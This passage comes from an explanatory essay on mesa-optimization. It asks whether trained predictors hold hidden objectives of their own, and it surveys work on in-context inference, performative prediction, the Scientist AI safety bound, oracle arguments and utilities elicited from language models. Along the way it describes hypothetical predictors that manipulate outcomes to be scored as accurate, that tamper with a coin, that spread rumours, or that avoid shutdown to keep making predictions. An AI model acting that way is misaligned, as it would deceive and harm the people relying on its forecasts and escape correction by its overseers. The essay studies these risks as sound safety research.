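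The strongest result of this kind comes from language models that nobody had trained on such processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. By then, Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, typically predicted about as accurately as an ideal predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

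Linear probes on the models' internal activity recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For most of the processes, readouts from the layers predicted the next letter better than the models' own outputs did. For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered clearly more about the belief states than the next-letter probabilities could explain.

Balcells and colleagues also edited the model's activity at the last ten positions to match a different belief state, and the model's prediction moved to the one the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Such tests matter because networks often contain quantities they don't use. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer trained to find a given digit of a number written in another base. The textbook method begins with a division, and the quotient was readable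 from the network's activity, but interventions showed that the network used a different method to reach its answer.

Editing a belief state usually also changes the next-letter prediction it contains, and that alone might have altered the output. Edits that did not change the next-letter prediction did affect later layers, but it is unclear whether they affected later predictions. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well, and the results were weaker for the smallest model.

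Even so, this is good evidence that large language models encode something close to a posterior and use at least part of it. But the formula program from the previous section does the same without a loss, so this is not evidence that the models have one.

### The closest candidate for a loss

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up to the gradient-descent paper, comes nearest to finding a loss. The researchers trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest sequences, each item was a linear function of the one before, plus noise. The function stayed the same within a sequence but changed from one sequence to the next, so to predict well, a network has to infer it from the items so far.

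A one-dimensional case shows how this becomes regression. The sequence 1, 2, 3 contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), which are the points in the first prompt of the table. The ridge slope is 4/3, so the predicted next item is 3 × 4/3 = 4. The trained networks appeared to work this way. Their first layer joined neighbouring items into pairs, and later layers gradually improved the prediction. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a network with seven standard layers fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a least-squares algorithm that the researchers had designed. The match is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the network.

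von Oswald and colleagues call the squared error over the earlier pairs the network's mesa-objective and describe their result as a toy model of mesa-optimization. Their probes found two quantities that became easier to read in later layers. One was the next item. The other was the current input after rescaling, which in one dimension is $x/(\sum x^2+1)$. A network that used the ridge formula would need both of these as well. The probes did not find the squared error itself or a comparison between possible slopes. The mesa-objective is part of the researchers' explanation of why the algorithm works, and whether gradient steps without a stored loss count as optimizing is the question that divided davidad and nostalgebraist.

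The researchers gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, written as a list of each $x$ followed by its $y$, so the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) become 1, 2, 2, 3. A network that pairs every item with the next also fits a false point, (2, 2), which lowers the ridge slope from 4/3 to 1.2. The trained networks lost accuracy in this way, and further training on a special separator between the examples reduced the problem. A learned procedure can therefore carry over to a new task and fit the wrong points, even though it contains no separate loss that someone could identify.

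Engineers can also build the least-squares problem into a network. The same researchers designed a *mesa-layer*, which solves the problem exactly at every position, and *MesaNet* (2025) uses layers of this kind in language models. A hybrid version predicted text best on most benchmarks, with the plain version close behind. Engineers put the loss into these layers, so the models' success is not evidence that ordinary training produces such a loss.

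*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that modified training made agents sensitive to risk, whereas standard training produces agents whose choices depend only on the average reward. A different loss therefore best fits the new agents' behaviour, but this does not show that they store a loss, because training could have put the difference into a fixed rule for choosing actions.

A convincing demonstration would require editing the loss. For a prompt with the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 4) and no penalty, the slope with the lowest squared error is 2, and the one with the lowest absolute error is 1. If a network scored slopes with a stored squared error, replacing it with absolute error should change the answer from 2 to 1 and produce matching changes on other prompts. None of these studies reports such an edit in a network trained only to predict.

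## Aiming at accuracy and aiming at outcomes

Suppose someone did find that a trained network uses squared error as a loss to work out its predictions. The network would then have a represented objective, but that objective would be about the accuracy of its reports, so it would not be outcome-directed. Accuracy and outcomes are harder to separate when a report can change the event it describes, which it can't in the coin example.

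### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. If the published probability is at least 50%, enough customers panic to make a run 80% likely. Otherwise, a run is 5% likely. This example simplifies one in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023).

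| Published report | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

A report is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Here 0.05 and 0.8 are both self-consistent, so either would be an accurate report.

A program could try every report, work out how customers would react to each, and print the one with the lowest expected squared error. It would print 0.05, which helps the bank, but it would print this only because a calm bank is easier to predict. The expected squared error of a self-consistent report $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is small whenever the event is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. If a low report made a run 30% likely and a high one made it 95% likely, the self-consistent reports would be 0.3 and 0.95, with errors of 0.21 and 0.0475.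 The same program would then print 0.95 and cause a run.

A second program could use the same loss without steering the outcome. It starts with a provisional report, calculates the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes that number, and holds this chance fixed while it finds the report with the lowest error. Then it repeats the process with the new report. It settles at 0.05 if it starts at 0.3, and at 0.8 if it starts at 0.6. The procedure doesn't favor either result, so which one the newspaper prints depends on the starting point.

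Both programs store squared error, and neither stores anything about banks. The first steers events because it counts changing the event as a way to lower its error. Finding squared error inside a network would therefore not rule out steering. An investigator would also have to find out which effects of a report the network includes in calculating the loss.

### When honesty doesn't get the best score

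Proper scoring rules are meant to give honest reports the best score, but most research on them assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Oesterheld and colleagues study what happens when the forecast can affect the event.

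The report with the best score may not even be self-consistent. Suppose the chance of a run rises smoothly with the published report $a$, as $f(a)=0.2+0.5a$. The only self-consistent report is 0.4. But the expected squared error is

$$f(a)(1-a)^2+(1-f(a))a^2=0.2+0.1a,$$

which is lowest at $a=0$. A system that picks reports for their score would announce that a run is impossible, although it would still happen one time in five.

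A small lie can lower the expected squared error. If the report moves from 0.4 to 0.39, the chance of a run falls to 0.395. The report is now off by 0.005, which adds only 0.000025 to the expected squared error. But the lower chance of a run also makes the outcome easier to predict, which reduces the error by about 0.001.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent when the effect of reports is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, except possibly when that report gives some outcome zero probability. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, scored by squared error. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

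If there are only two outcomes and a limit on how strongly reports can affect them, a suitable scoring rule can make the best report as close to honest as one likes. The rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict badly where the reward is small. It also favours either the lowest or the highest self-consistent report, which still gives the system a reason to steer the outcome. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for every effect within the limit.

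### What ordinary training rewards

Whether a trained predictor behaves more like the first program or the second depends on how it was trained. For a smooth effect $f$, the slope of the expected squared error has two parts:

$$2\,(a-f(a))\;+\;(1-2a)\,f'(a).$$

The first part pushes the report towards the actual chance of a run. The second comes from the report's effect on that chance, and rewards steering. In the smooth example, the two parts are $a-0.4$ and $0.5-a$. Training on the first part alone settles at the honest report of 0.4. The two parts always sum to 0.1, so training on the full slope pushes the report down to 0.

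Ordinary supervised training uses only the first part. It compares each prediction with what happened and adjusts the network as if the outcome had been fixed in advance. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this training can settle at self-consistent reports if reports don't affect events too strongly.

A predictor trained only on old records may not be self-consistent. If one in ten similar banks had a run before the newspaper began publishing forecasts, the network would learn to output 0.1, but publishing that number would reduce the chance of a run to 0.05.

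Selection after training can also reintroduce the reward for steering. Suppose the newspaper trains several copies from different starting points, and some settle on a report of 0.05 and others on 0.8. It tests each copy on a different bank for a year and keeps those with the lowest error. Ordinary training gave no copy a preference between the two reports, but the newspaper has selected predictors whose forecasts make events predictable.

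### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to design training so that none of these rewards can arise. The core of their proposed system, Scientist AI, is a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and gives the probability that it is true.

Before training, a separate process rewrites the data so that most text counts as evidence that someone said something. "The coin is heads-heavy" becomes "Ann wrote that the coin is heads-heavy", and the predictor has to infer whether Ann was right. Bengio and colleagues want text that expresses goals to serve as evidence about people, rather than as behaviour for the predictor to imitate. They give requirements for the rewriting process but no finished algorithm.

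The training loss must be zero for the Bayesian posterior given the data, and positive for every other predictor. The coin network had the same relationship with its base objective. This requirement does not guarantee a harmless predictor, even though the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on any further aim. Bengio and colleagues write that "This alone is not enough to prevent implicit agency in practice," where implicit agency means goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Real training stops before the loss reaches zero, and many different predictors have the same positive loss, so the loss function cannot determine which of them training will produce.

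They therefore require that the loss, the updates and the choice of which version to keep not depend on the consequences of deploying the predictor's answers. The newspaper's year-long trial would break this rule. So would training a chatbot on human feedback, since it rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. The predictor may still learn to *forecast* consequences, and developers may include what happened after deployment in the data for a later training run.

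In the bank example, the predictor would separately estimate how likely a run is for each number the newspaper might publish. The probability is 0.05 if the newspaper publishes 0.3, and 0.8 if it publishes 0.8. Each case has one correct answer, so the predictor never has to choose between the two self-consistent reports. Ordinary code around the predictor makes that choice using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the report that makes harm less likely.

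There might be no self-consistent report if high reports calmed customers and low ones alarmed them. Suppose a report of 0.5 or more makes a run 5% likely and a lower one makes it 80% likely. The code could then publish the number closest to correct. That number is just below 0.5, which is about 0.3 too low.

#### Swapping the names of future outcomes

Bengio and colleagues use relabellings of the future to define precisely what it means to have no stake in the outcome. A permitted relabelling leaves the past unchanged and doesn't change any probability under the prior. For example, if someone will flip a fair coin tomorrow, swapping "heads" and "tails" is permitted. A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if it gives the same probability to a statement and to its relabelled version. In the coin example, it has to give heads and tails equal probability.

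The exact posterior always meets this condition. If $D$ is the data, the probability of $y$ given $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\frac{P_0(x,y,D)}{P_0(x,D)},$$

where $P_0$ is the prior. Relabelling changes neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction.

This condition can rule out some kinds of steering. In one of their examples, a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published report, as long as the report is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every report in this range is self-consistent, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. A predictor aiming to bring the counter to 5 could report 3/4 whenever the counter was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

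Up and down are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives 3/4 at −3 must give 1/4 at 3. The predictor that steers towards 5 gives 3/4 at both, so it violates the condition. But a predictor that steers towards 0 can satisfy it, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition has this limit.

We can infer little about the bank from the condition, because a run and a quiet day are not equally likely under either report, so we can't swap them. A predictor that always gives the same output also satisfies the condition, so the condition doesn't require accuracy.

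A half-trained predictor may violate the condition just by making lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require the training process to meet it, rather than every predictor produced along the way. They say the condition is hard to check from behaviour, and they leave open exactly how it relates to their plainer rule against rewarding consequences.

#### The bound on dangerous predictors

Their main safety theorem is about predictors that training might produce before it reaches the posterior. It assumes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of some specified harm by too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, deploying it raises the odds of the harm above a set limit, compared with never answering.

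Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C\,R.$$

The bound holds because, after training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most $CR$, so the average over all bands is too. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training raises this share at most a hundredfold, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. The bound is useful only if $R$ and $C$ are small.

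Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, while the predictor checks its replies. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all 10,000 happening would be $10^{-20000}$.

They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a single flaw could cause all of these mistakes. A predictor that ignores the chatbot's reply will estimate that releasing it adds no risk, so it will approve all 10,000 replies. Untrained networks may well have this flaw. Training on enough safety questions would give such a predictor a high loss, but $R$ is the worst share in *any* band, including high-loss bands. A refined bound in an appendix helps by treating each band separately.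 Bengio and colleagues also say there that dangerous predictors may no longer be rare if the relevant mistakes hardly affect the loss.

They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards dangerous consequences. Any increase would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something that training does favour. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such links exist in the case of mesa-optimizers. If internal search helps a network predict, training could make search much more common without rewarding any consequence of deployment, and some of the networks that search might have harmful objectives. The theorem expresses this worry in terms of the size of $C$, but does not determine that size. Neither $C$ nor $R$ can be calculated in practice. Testing many networks could show that $R$ is too large for a proposed system, but could not prove that it is small.

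The safety argument must also assume that even the exact posterior would be safe to deploy with the guardrail. The guardrail allows an answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01. If 1,000 such increases add up, they can turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse and agents that people build around the predictor.

#### Whether a capable system has to act

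A predictor that only answers questions might be less competitive than systems that run experiments, search databases and execute code. In an appendix on capability without goal-directedness, Bengio and colleagues reply that other parts of the system can do these things. The surrounding code may call a tool if this makes the answer to the current question more accurate. The predictor then receives the result as information. If a learned component chooses the tools, a call should count as successful only if it brings the predictions closer to the posterior.

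This shows that a system can act without its predictor having aims of its own, but the whole system may still be unsafe because the surrounding code may pursue a goal. They also warn that their argument no longer applies if the predictor learns by interacting with the world and receiving feedback on the results.

### Whether choosing what to compute is a goal

Yudkowsky (2008) argued earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that no powerful predictor could be this passive. To the proposal that an AI built only to answer questions would need no goals, he replies that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". To answer hard questions, it has to decide what information to acquire and which problem-solving strategies to use. Good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs, and he argues that only a powerful optimization process could find them.

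In the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness*, a user named Shane describes a machine that takes in data, updates a huge probability distribution and halts. He compares it to "a really fancy version of GZIP", a program that compresses files. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if this machine searched through arbitrary programs for one that predicts well, and the best one contained a self-improving AI. Shane agrees this could be a problem, but says he has a fixed statistical method in mind. Yudkowsky then asks whether that method could discover Newton's laws, because if it couldn't, it would fall well short of what Yudkowsky means by an oracle.

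Neural networks fall somewhere between these two machines. Training searches through a vast range of computations, but only those the architecture allows. Shane's example shows that prediction as such doesn't require a goal, but not what training will find when the prediction problem is hard.

A version of the coin example helps show what kind of goal Yudkowsky's argument supports. Suppose a predictor has time to read only one of two files before it predicts the next flip. One file records an earlier flip of the chosen coin, and the other a flip of an unrelated coin. A subroutine calculates what the predictor's expected squared error would be after reading each file.

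| Choice | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Read the unrelated file | 16/64 |
| Read the relevant file | 15/64 |
| Get someone to swap in a double-headed coin | 0 |

If the subroutine can choose only between the files, it picks the relevant one. Because it searches and stores a loss, it meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer. But its choice affects only what the predictor learns, not the probability that the next flip is heads. If the third choice is also available and the subroutine correctly calculates its effect, the same loss leads it to tamper with the coin. Choosing computations in order to predict well is therefore an objective, but it leads the subroutine to change the world only if the subroutine has options that would do so and includes their effects in its calculation.

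The subroutine may not need an objective. Training could build in a fixed rule to read the relevant file, which would be amortized rather than direct optimization. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish which kind of optimization a network will use.

The time span of the objective also matters. One commenter imagines an AI that values the total number of correct predictions it has made. It would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then make no more predictions. An AI that only tries to make its current answer accurate has no such reason once it has answered.

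#### The reply from Cohen and Hutter

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, respond to Yudkowsky's argument as it applies to systems that learn to predict what people would do. They reconstruct it as follows. Good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and these decisions serve the goal of accuracy. Most goals are easiest to achieve with control over humanity and its resources. The part of the system that directs its attention will realize this and try to take control.

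They object that the claim about "most goals" is more plausible for long-term goals than for getting one prediction right. Their main objection concerns what the subroutine would have to believe about its choices. It could model them as affecting only the current computation, until the answer comes out, or as affecting a physical computer on Earth and, through it, everything else.

Both models fit the subroutine's past experience equally well. Engineers build computers so that a calculation affects nothing outside the machine until it produces an output, and anything that happens afterward is irrelevant to that prediction's accuracy. Cohen and Hutter argue that the first model is much simpler and that the subroutine will therefore use it. A subroutine using that model would have no reason to look for ways to influence the outside world.

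Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a good predictor of human behaviour has a detailed model of Earth, including the computer it runs on, that model describes only what the computer actually does. To compare options, the subroutine would need to predict what would happen under each choice it could make. That requires an extra link between its choices and the state of the computer, and this link would not have improved any past prediction.

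This is a good reason to expect a narrow model, but they don't measure how much simpler a narrow model is. For a large network that already represents many facts about computers and AI training, the extra link might add little complexity. In that case, their argument depends on training having no reason to add the link.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss Yudkowsky's later argument, from 2023, that a predictor that can simulate people making plans must itself contain the ability to plan. They agree that it may, but a planning subroutine needs to be given a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. To predict how someone would arrange the manufacture of computers, the predictor might work out which emails that person would send, but it doesn't send them, so no computers get made. Similarly, a predictor that works out which coin a gambler hoping for heads would choose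 represents the gambler's outcome-directed objective without adopting it. However, the plan can have its usual effects if a person or another program carries out the predicted actions.

Their reply to the original argument is strongest for a network that trains on fixed data and produces each prediction in a single uninterrupted computation, and much weaker for one that can use tools before it answers. Suppose the bank predictor is allowed to email customers to ask about their plans, and its training rewards accurate final forecasts. Some of the emails start rumours, which make a run almost certain and therefore easy to predict. The predictor's choices now have visible effects before it answers, and modelling those effects would help it score well. Training could reward it for sending such emails even though the only stated objective is accuracy.

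## What remains of the argument for mesa-optimization

The argument from good inference to a hidden objective had five steps, and most of them need qualifying.

1. *Training on enough varied data yields a predictor that infers well.* This holds closely for small networks on problems with known answers. For language models the evidence is mixed, and nobody knows which prior to compare them with.
2. *A predictor that infers well is admissible.* Reporting the sample means of three or more quantities is a counterexample. Real networks are at best nearly admissible, which leaves their behaviour on rare inputs almost unconstrained.
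3. *Every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, given a loss function.* With finitely many states and randomized rules, this is a theorem. But whoever applies it has to choose the loss first.
4. *A Bayes rule minimizes expected loss.* This is true by definition, and just as true of two numbers on a scrap of paper.
5. *So the predictor has an objective, which may differ from the base objective.* This follows only for as-if objectives. The first four steps don't mention a loss that does any work inside the predictor, or a preference about how the world turns out.

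The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect mesa-optimizers, but it doesn't rule them out. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term, argues on other grounds that they might arise.

### The argument from search

Hubinger and colleagues ask which kinds of network are likely to result from training. Without using Wald's theorem, they argue that on some tasks a network that searches will do better, or be simpler, than one that doesn't.

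"Risks from Learned Optimization" first considers the variety of tasks. It measures optimization by how many times the set of candidates is halved, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten halvings, or 10 bits. Training can use its bits to tune fixed responses to each kind of problem, or to build a search that contributes bits of its own whenever the network is given a problem.

Suppose there are $N$ kinds of problem, and each needs completely different behaviour. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, and building a search that contributes $x$ bits uses up $f(x)$ of them. Each problem then gets

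$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

The tuning has to be divided among all $N$ kinds of problem, but the search applies in full to each. The example below uses the made-up values $P=10{,}000$ and $f(x)=x^2$.

| Kinds of problem | Best amount of search (bits) | Total per problem (bits) | Total without search (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

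With ten kinds of problem, a search is barely worth building. With a thousand, it is worth spending the whole of training on it.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For predictors, the most doubtful assumption is that different problems need completely different behaviour. In the coin example, one formula gives the right report for every sequence of flips, so $N$ is effectively 1. Varied data favours general methods, of which search is only one kind.

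Their second consideration is compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a list of every turn in a long maze is more complex than a short program that finds a path through any maze. Training might therefore produce the path-finding program even if it used only one maze. But simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and search would not help classify random noise.

Compression doesn't favour search in the coin example. The formula program is much shorter than a table that lists the report for every sequence of 20 flips. The search program is longer than the formula program, because it contains the same calculation of $w$, the probability of the heads-heavy coin, plus a stored loss and a loop. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best report is the probability itself, so a predictor that has calculated the probability doesn't need to search for it.

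Search could still help a network work out the probability. To predict a chess champion's next move, a network might look for strong moves, and it would then contain a way to score chess positions. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that predicting human decisions may require something like human judgement, and that a network could reuse that machinery to pursue an objective of its own. But a network can represent someone else's goal without adopting it, as Cohen and Hutter argued.

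The 2019 paper also lists reasons why training might not produce a search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may be no more useful than none. Limits on computing time favour answers worked out during training. These limits matter less for a network that can store intermediate results, as models do when they write out their reasoning.

The best evidence that variety in training tasks favours general methods comes from Raventós and colleagues, whose transformer moved towards ridge regression once it was trained on enough tasks. But nobody has shown that the network compares possible answers using a stored loss. A more direct test would be to train networks on increasing numbers of problems that have no common formula, and check whether an editable score appears.

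Even if a network were shown to perform search, it might not have coherent objectives. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search produces such objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. They also focus mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn reward, so applying their argument to a network trained only to predict needs further justification.

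### When the mesa-objective differs from the base objective

Suppose two search programs both output 0.625 after heads and 0.375 after tails. The first stores an even prior and uses squared error as its loss. The second stores a prior of 3/4 for the heads-heavy coin and triples the squared error if the coin is tails-heavy. The base objective is squared error over an even mixture of coins.

Someone who has only the reports can describe either program either way. The claim "its objective differs from the base objective" is true under one description and false under the other, so for as-if objectives it has no definite truth value until someone fixes the prior. Fixing the prior at 1/2 rules out the unequal weights, but log loss and many other losses still fit the reports.

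The claim does have a definite answer for represented objectives, because reading the two programs shows that the first stores the base objective's loss and the second doesn't. This difference can affect later behaviour. If someone tells both programs that the coins are equally likely, and each replaces its stored prior with 1/2, the first program's reports stay the same, while the second's change to 0.5 after heads and 0.3 after tails.

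#### Whether objective, data and prior form a unit

Some alignment researchers object to separating the objective from the data and the prior at all. Suppose someone swaps heads and tails when recording the second flip of every training pair. The network will learn to report 0.375 after heads. It would learn the same thing from correct records if the loss compared its report with the chance of tails. The same mistake can therefore be described as bad data or a bad objective.

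On this view, we can judge an objective only together with the data and prior used with it. If people got all three right, the best possible result of training would be what they wanted. The only remaining danger would be that an imperfect search settled on something worse, perhaps because an unwanted agent inside the model had exploited the search's flaws.

Others reply that training usually isn't a search with a complete scoring rule. The coin network's training data don't score a report on a coin that lands on its edge, so something else about training has to determine that report. Engineers rarely write down a prior for such cases. They also use methods such as stopping training early, which can work well even though it doesn't minimize the training loss. An unwanted objective could enter through whatever determines the outputs that the scoring rule leaves open.

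This part of the problem also needs different tools. Statisticians usually judge a prior by its average error, but a system that rarely errs could still make a mistake when it would do the most harm. So it makes sense to study this danger separately, even if the prior belongs to a larger unit.

The unit view is right about as-if objectives, since weights can move freely between the prior and the loss. But we can't use it to determine what a network contains. The two search programs have identical training losses, so the same combination of objective, data and prior could produce either one.

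### How well as-if objectives predict behaviour

The best defence of as-if objectives is that they are useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in treating something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo. A full mechanical description would mostly be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" predicts a lot of its play. The network can play well without searching ahead, so the description is useful even if nothing inside the network scores possible moves.

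Orseau and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. They watch a triangle move around a grid with four coloured balloons and compare two explanations of its path. The triangle may be a "device", which chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it, or an "agent", which heads for one of the balloons but occasionally makes mistakes. They start with even odds and use Bayes' theorem to find which explanation the path supports.

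| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative. Following Dennett, they describe a thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if it's too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The coin predictor is similar, because its two reports are about as short as a description of the loss and prior that they fit.

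MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better than chance we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The mouse's score is

$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln\tfrac12\approx0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always goes the other way gets the same score, because the measure counts consistent avoidance as equally strong evidence of a goal.

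A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so the coin predictor scores zero for making the next flip come up heads, as it should. But in the bank example, the measure can't distinguish the goal of accuracy from the goal of producing a particular outcome. Suppose a predictor can publish only 0.05 or 0.8 and always publishes 0.05. Publishing 0.05 is the better choice both for preventing a run and for lowering the expected squared error, so the predictor scores 0.69 for each goal.

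The brick problem also returns when the observer looks at the system's own outputs. With a flexible enough set of goals, any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. They add that a goal may predict behaviour well in one set of situations but fail in another. Understanding the mechanism could avoid this problem, but they consider behavioural methods more practical for now. Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical, and argue that behavioural measures also struggle with vague goals and with several agents acting at once.

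#### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Even a known goal may not be enough to predict what a system will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments and wants patients to get better. It knows exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients, where treatment A succeeds 40% of the time and treatment B 60%. We may still be unable to predict which treatment it will choose when some patients also take a drug that changes their blood pressure.

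Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data. In the first, A succeeds in 20% of patients on the new drug and B in 80%. In the second, A succeeds in 80% and B in 40%. An observer who knows the AI's goal and all its past behaviour, but not which model it has learned, can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues derive the exact range of possibilities. In this case, the AI might believe that B's success rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher. In other cases the whole range is above or below zero, so the observer can rule out a choice.

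If the AI has adopted a goal that only resembles the intended one, the range is wider. Suppose that, for every combination of treatment and blood pressure, at least 90% of the outcomes that count as success for the doctors also count as success for the AI. The range is then from 64 points lower to 82 points higher. If nobody knows how the two goals are related, past behaviour doesn't narrow the range at all. People who worry about mesa-optimizers are usually in this last position, so as-if objectives are least useful to them.

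### Utilities elicited from language models

Several groups have tried to measure the goals of language models from their choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 models which of two states of the world they preferred, using 500 descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

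$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models fit this description better and had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

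Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Besides the models' choices, they offer two kinds of evidence. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The probe results show that the information is present, but not that the models use it to choose. The open-ended questions still ask for a preference, so they don't test whether the same utilities guide other behaviour.

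Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran such a test. They first measured the preferences of seven models in the same way, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked high and the other offered one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

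| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong urging to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models had room to improve, since urging them to do well raised the quality of their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Harmful outcomes described in a similar prompt did make their work worse, which is some evidence against the explanation that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model will work towards what it chooses. They also describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted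 their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) provides better support for as-if objectives. Three models played games in which their own earnings could conflict with their partner's earnings, equality or the environment. In one game, each token a player contributed lowered that player's earnings but raised the pair's total. The researchers jointly estimated how much weight a model gave to each concern and how short-sighted and error-prone it was, because a small contribution might come from poor planning instead of selfishness.

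Utilities from 15 preference tests, ten established and five designed for the study, did not consistently predict how the models played. But a description fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the others, as a useful as-if objective should. Most of the models' apparent values came from their prompts, however. Abels and colleagues had assigned them 24 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and the inferred weights broadly matched these instructions. The result is therefore better evidence that models can act on a goal someone gives them than that training gave them goals of their own.

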